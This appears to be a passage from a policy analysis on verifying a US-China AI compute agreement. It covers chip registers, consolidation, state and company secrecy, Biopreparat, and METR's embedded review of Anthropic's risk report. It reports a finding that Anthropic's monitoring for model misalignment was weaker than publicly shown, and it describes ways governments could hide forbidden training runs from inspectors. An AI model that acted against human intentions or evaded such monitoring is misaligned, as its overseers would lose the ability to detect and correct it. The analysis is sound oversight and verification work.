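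Consolidation therefore helps with the count only if something also improves the estimate of the total or finds the remaining chips directly. Factory monitoring would improve the estimate for new chips. As *How to Catch a GPU* points out, if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, inspectors need to search only for those that existed when the agreement began. This keeps the number of chips that could be missing from growing but does not reduce it. If the country added three million perfectly tracked chips, the error would fall from 10% of the total to about 6%, but 500,000 chips could still be missing. Scher and colleagues say that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

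An error of 10% would be good by present standards. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide to the companies that owned them. Further work could probably trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

The figures for China are less certain, largely because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000. China had acquired about 1.2 million more by legal import or domestic production. The total could be between about 1.5 and 2.8 million, or from 20% below the central estimate of about 1.9 million to 50% above it. Epoch AI relied on court cases and investigations that tracked chips leaving legal trade, and on reports about the dealers who sold them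 in China. Both depended on people outside the state talking to prosecutors or journalists. A Chinese national project that bought directly from smugglers would leave less evidence of sales by dealers.

China would find it even harder to count American chips because there are so many. A 10% error on 16 million H100-equivalents is 1.6 million, enough for five of the 320,000-chip runs and not far short of China's entire stock at the end of 2025. To rule out even one such run, China would have to count American chips to within 2%. American inspectors might accept a percentage standard that sounded fair to both sides, but Chinese inspectors should not.

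Even a perfect register of chips inside China would also miss the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries through cloud services. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents through the cloud. The range is wide because providers do not publish the figure. American companies own many of the chips outside China, so the US government could order those companies to report large Chinese customers. But a register under the example agreement would have to record who is using a chip as well as where it is.

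### Declared, secret and partial consolidation

Monitoring would probably become easier if a country consolidated openly under an existing agreement. The project with four million chips, for example, might occupy five declared sites in a country where private owners also register their chips and inspectors watch the factories. Inspectors could stay at all five sites and check a random sample of chips against the register. Intelligence agencies would have fewer declared data centres to follow, so they could spend more time on places that should contain no AI chips. The project could still perform 10^26 operations in under nine hours, so the monitoring devices would have to be working before the chips were brought together. The parties could make that a condition of moving the chips.

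Secret consolidation before an agreement is the worst case. The rival can no longer track the chips when it most wants to know about them, and may start a secret project of its own in response. If the two governments later negotiate, each will have to explain several years of hidden purchases and transfers. Even a cooperative government might have to open any site on request, as South Africa did for the IAEA. Doubts about hidden chips would fade slowly as the chips aged. Berg and Ho spread the cost of a chip over four years, but a state could keep old ones running for longer.

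Governments can reduce this risk before any secret project starts. Scher and colleagues recommend that they use intelligence and voluntary disclosure to locate large clusters before an agreement. Today's company filings and permits would serve as a baseline. If a government later took over existing data centres, its rival would already know their locations and approximate size. The baseline would not show new sites or chips that the government quietly removed from the old ones.

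Partial consolidation seems the most likely outcome in both countries, given their direction so far. Suppose the project holds one million of the five million chips and private companies hold the rest. The companies still publish accounts, apply for permits and lose staff to one another, so outsiders can follow most of the industry. They can also learn something about the project, because chips that a manufacturer has sold but no company seems to own may have gone to the government. But if inspectors know the private holdings only to within 10%, their count could be off by 400,000 chips, which is more than the large run needs.

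The government could also easily use the companies' chips for the project. It could rent private clusters for a few weeks, or requisition them under a law like the Defense Production Act, and return them before the next update of the register. The inspecting state would have to monitor private clusters in much the same way as the project's own, and require the government to declare any large transfer of chips or computing time between them. If the agreement covered only the project, the government could do its forbidden training on the other four million chips.

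## State secrecy and company secrecy compared

When a government borrows private clusters, the same buildings hold both state and company secrets. Either can be a reason to keep an inspector out, but the inspector has to persuade the government in one case and the company in the other.

### Who can let an inspector in

Suppose Chinese inspectors want the chip-use log of a declared American data centre. If a company owns the log, its management can hand it over as long as export controls and customer contracts allow it. If the log is classified, an official has to authorise the disclosure, and the company's wishes hardly matter. State and company secrecy differ in six ways that could decide whether the inspection succeeds.

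| Point | Company secrecy | State secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Who can consent to access | Management, and customers for some data | The government, often after several agencies agree |
| Which law forbids disclosure | Trade-secret law, contracts, export controls | Secrecy law |
| Who answers for a violation | The company under domestic law, and the state if the treaty makes it responsible | The state |
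| Trained escorts | Common at chemical plants, rare at AI companies | Common in the armed forces, rare in intelligence agencies |
| What a leak costs | Sales and a technical lead | A military advantage or an intelligence source |
| Who can overrule a refusal | A court | The head of government, but no foreign authority |

A treaty can change some of these entries. Under general international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own agencies, but for a company's conduct only in limited circumstances, such as when the state directed it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for everything their nationals do in space, including private activities. If the example agreement had a similar clause, the United States would be responsible for an undeclared run by one of its companies.

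The harm from a company leak is closer to the harm from a state leak in AI than in most industries. A chemical company whose recipe leaks mainly loses sales, but a frontier laboratory's training methods could help a rival state. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues that American laboratories are already strategic sites that Chinese intelligence is very likely targeting, and that the government should treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Arnold also cites an attack that reconstructed the design of a small AI model from the power consumption of the hardware running it. If the attack works on large models, an inspector's power readings could be as sensitive in a company's data centre as in an army's.

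### The case that state secrecy suits inspection better

One argument for state secrecy is that governments sign treaties, can authorise the disclosure of their own secrets and have hosted foreign inspectors before. A company is not a party to the treaty and may go to court to keep inspectors out.

Governments sign treaties on behalf of companies as well as themselves. International inspectors have inspected commercial chemical plants thousands of times since 1997, because governments passed laws requiring the owners to cooperate. State ownership mainly saves the time needed to pass such laws and obtain warrants.

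A government's power to authorise disclosure is an advantage, at least where no born-secret rule applies, but a company can authorise disclosure too, and sometimes faster. Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment in September 2026, and by 15 October it had started giving a team from an American non-profit access similar to an employee's. The company would surely have hesitated longer over a team from Beijing.

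Past experience with inspectors is of limited use here, because much of it was gained by agencies that might not run a secret AI project. American missile crews hosted Soviet inspectors for years, but the National Security Agency has no comparable record at its computing centres, and a secret AI project might well resemble those centres more than a missile base. China has admitted international inspectors to chemical plants and some civilian nuclear sites, but never to its nuclear forces, so its military would have to learn most of what hosting inspectors involves from the beginning.

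### The case that it suits inspection worse

Critics of state secrecy can argue that criminal penalties for disclosure, agencies' power to block access and the lack of outside scrutiny could help a government hide a violation.

The difference in penalties between state and company secrecy matters less than one might expect. An American who passes defence secrets to a foreign government can go to prison for life, and someone who steals a trade secret for a foreign government can get up to 15 years under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Neither law punishes a properly authorised disclosure. An engineer who warned China about a hidden run without authorisation would risk a long prison sentence in either case, but one ordered to answer an inspector's questions would not.

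Agency vetoes are a bigger problem. If eight agencies had to approve a visit, and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all eight would agree only 43% of the time. A determined president can overrule them, as Reagan overruled officials who disliked the INF inspections. But it is easier for a president to do this for one treaty than for every visit and disputed document, so the agencies have to consent before the agreement takes effect.

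Government secrecy reduces scrutiny. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that days after the June executive order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. In September, a group of advocates asked the president to publish the confidential framework for reviewing models (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). De Mooy proposes that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. For the example agreement, the equivalent would be to publish how many large runs a country had declared but keep their purpose secret.

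American rules forbid officials from classifying information to conceal violations of the law. But the officials who apply these rules work inside the classification system, so a foreign government has little reason to rely on the rules.

Company secrecy can also hide violations. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the exhaust pollution only while the test lasted. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring emissions on the road, which they could do because the cars were publicly available. Outsiders have no such access to a model that exists only inside an intelligence agency. A forbidden training run by a company or a state would be hard to detect from outside until someone used the model, but a company has a strong commercial reason to sell access to it.

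### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and production of biological weapons. At about the time the convention took effect, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did make some, but army generals ran it and its main purpose was to develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. It grew to dozens of sites and tens of thousands of employees.

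The civilian front was useful because vaccine makers need much of the same equipment as weapons makers. A large fermenter could be explained as vaccine equipment. State secrecy kept most employees from giving a different explanation, and the convention had no inspectors to check what the equipment was used for.

Western governments got their best evidence from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, who defected to Britain in October 1989. In January 1991, after American and British protests, the Soviet government let experts from both countries visit four sites. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, recalled in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that the hosts planned to take up the visitors' time with long meals and speeches. The visitors still saw chambers for testing aerosols and production capacity that was hard to justify for vaccines. They left convinced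 that the programme was offensive, and President Yeltsin admitted this in 1992.

That September, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with sampling and interviews. The visits had to respect proprietary information, a limit normally associated with companies, even though the Russian sites had belonged to a state weapons programme. The three governments left military sites for later. Russia never opened its military biological institutes, and the visits had stopped by the mid-1990s.

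Biopreparat is strong evidence that state secrecy can hide a huge violation for 15 years or more. It is weaker evidence that secrecy can defeat inspection, because nobody inspected it until 1991, and experts then learned a good deal from even a short, obstructed visit. The government could also grant access as soon as its leaders decided to, which supports the case for dealing with states. An AI agreement should not treat a company's name on a building as proof of who controls it. If the example agreement had looser rules for commercial clusters, a government could run its secret project through a cloud company.

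### The protocol that Washington rejected in 2001

Biopreparat was one reason members of the convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities, accept some randomly chosen visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft. He said it would do little to detect or deter cheating and would put both national security and confidential business information at risk.

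The concern about business secrets was genuine. The association representing large American drug companies had opposed routine visits because it feared that inspectors would steal valuable microbes or production methods. But the same companies regularly admitted inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, whom American law forbids to reveal trade secrets. They worried about who the new inspectors would be and how well the new organisation would protect what it learned. The chemical industry had been more supportive a few years earlier, when its American trade association helped work out the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and urged the Senate to approve the treaty.

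The government also had its own secrets. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from parts anyone could buy. Officials said both projects were defensive and legal. But the United States had not mentioned them in its annual declarations under the convention, and inspectors might have asked awkward questions about them.

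It is unclear which kind of secret mattered more, or whether either was decisive. If the administration truly believed that the protocol could not detect cheating, even a small risk to secrets would have been enough reason to reject it. Still, the episode makes it harder to treat state and company secrecy as alternatives. Companies can ask a government to refuse inspections for them, and a government can cite companies' secrets when it would rather not discuss its own. American negotiators of the example agreement would hear from the cloud companies as well as the Pentagon.

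### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI companies have recently let some outsiders see a great deal. METR, the non-profit whose staff Anthropic admitted in October, evaluates frontier AI models and the risks they pose. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR says that none of the information redacted from the report was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

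*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's judgement of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The METR team worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Its best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, but it found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Some examples omitted from the public version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

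An outside reader of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) would therefore have formed too favourable an impression on that point. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

The terms have since become more generous. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. The company can no longer veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), but it can still require redactions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's own research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found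 most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and whether they depended on redacted evidence.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, partly disagreed with the company. METR accepted that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The arrangement therefore let a well-informed outsider dissent, although readers cannot check much of the evidence.

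Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. Under the example agreement, China would need some of that information to check a declaration. Anthropic is willing to show sensitive material to METR, so the obstacle is who would see it and what they might do with it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 calls for four layers of control at each of the six companies that signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a board committee oversees them all. The companies have promised to hire the outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will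 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but no date is set for finishing the first audit.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists six signatories, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which own many of the largest American data centres. The auditors will look at risks such as models that hack other systems, but their work under the accord does not include counting chips or confirming the size of training runs. An auditor with access to a company's systems could do this work fairly easily if a later agreement required it.

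### What would survive classification

If the government classified a laboratory's frontier work, METR's employees would need security clearances, which can take many months and normally exclude foreign citizens. The government would also gain a veto over what they publish, because people with access to the most sensitive classified information must submit their writing about it for review.

Under state secrecy, METR might keep its right to disclose that something is missing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, often publishes an open version of a classified report and tells readers that it has left material out. A similar rule for AI would at least keep readers from mistaking a reassuring summary for a full account. But the government could withhold even that notice if the project's existence were secret.

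The accord's four layers could continue in a classified company if the auditors and the board committee had clearances. Arnold's proposal for high-risk models also includes data centres that the government audits. But the director of national intelligence chairs the task force that set the accord's deadlines. If the state took over a laboratory, the official who supervised its auditors might also be responsible for part of what they were auditing. A state project might also have no independent board to hear a complaint.

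### Could cleared auditors satisfy a foreign state?

One possible compromise is for cleared Americans to inspect American classified sites and report to China, while cleared Chinese auditors inspect Chinese sites and report to the United States. No foreigner would see any secrets, but each government could discipline its own auditors or suppress their findings.

Suppose China thinks there is a 20% chance that the United States is cheating. American auditors would detect cheating 80% of the time and would never accuse an honest site. If they always reported what they found, a clean report would reduce China's estimate to about 5%. If China believed that Washington would suppress nine out of ten bad reports, a cheating United States would still produce a clean report 92% of the time, and the estimate would fall only to about 19%. It would fall below 10% only if China believed that Washington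 would suppress fewer than about three in ten. Better auditors would hardly help, because China's doubt is about whether Washington would let them report what they find.

Such doubts have a precedent. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet medical officials blamed contaminated meat, and several American scientists found this plausible when some of the officials presented their evidence in the United States in 1988. Matthew Meselson and colleagues did not show that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory until after foreign researchers had worked in the city in the early 1990s.

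The IAEA uses domestic controllers without depending on their honesty. Each state with a standard safeguards agreement must keep its own accounts of nuclear material, which the agency checks with independent measurements. Cleared auditors could do much of the work at a classified data centre, subject to similar independent checks. They could count the racks and read the logs, while China chose which racks to open and supplied sealed devices for comparison. They could also send their reports to the joint secretariat and their own government at the same time, which would make the reports harder to suppress.

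Without any such independent check, domestic auditors are mainly useful to the host state, which has to know what its laboratories are doing before it can make an accurate declaration. They help against a rogue company, but not against a government that has decided to cheat. The United States would have at least as much reason to doubt Chinese auditors as China would have to doubt American ones, because Chinese auditors have fewer independent courts and newspapers to turn to if an official suppresses their findings.

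### A private laboratory with classified contracts

The most likely arrangement in the near future is a private company doing classified work for the government. The company cannot disclose the government's secrets without permission, and a federal official normally cannot disclose the company's. An inspector may therefore need permission from both, and sometimes from more than one agency, to read a single log.

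Each permission can also expose the other party's secret. Suppose inspectors know that a site has 64,000 GB200-generation chips, and the company shows them that its commercial run uses 50,000. If all the chips are busy, the inspectors can infer that a secret job is using the other 14,000, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about six weeks. The Pentagon would then have reason to stop the company from disclosing its commercial figures. A device that checked the whole site and reported only whether any undeclared job had crossed the threshold would avoid this, because neither party would have to reveal its share.

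Uranium enrichment is an encouraging example. Urenco, a European company, enriches uranium in centrifuges whose design is commercially valuable, and which governments classify because it could help a state make bombs. In 1983 a group of governments and inspectorates agreed on how to inspect such plants. IAEA inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking, a limited number of times a year, under terms that protect the design. The operator and the governments consented in advance, so inspectors do not have to negotiate with each of them at every visit. The parties were friendlier with one another than the United States and China are, and the inspectors worked for an international agency, but the inspections have continued for decades.

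The US government could make access for treaty inspectors a condition of every classified AI contract, and China could do the same with its contractors. Companies that want the work already accept intrusive security rules, so most would probably accept this one. Government agencies might be harder to persuade. If each agency kept the right to make exceptions on the day of an inspection, it could refuse entry to inspectors even when the company was cooperating fully.
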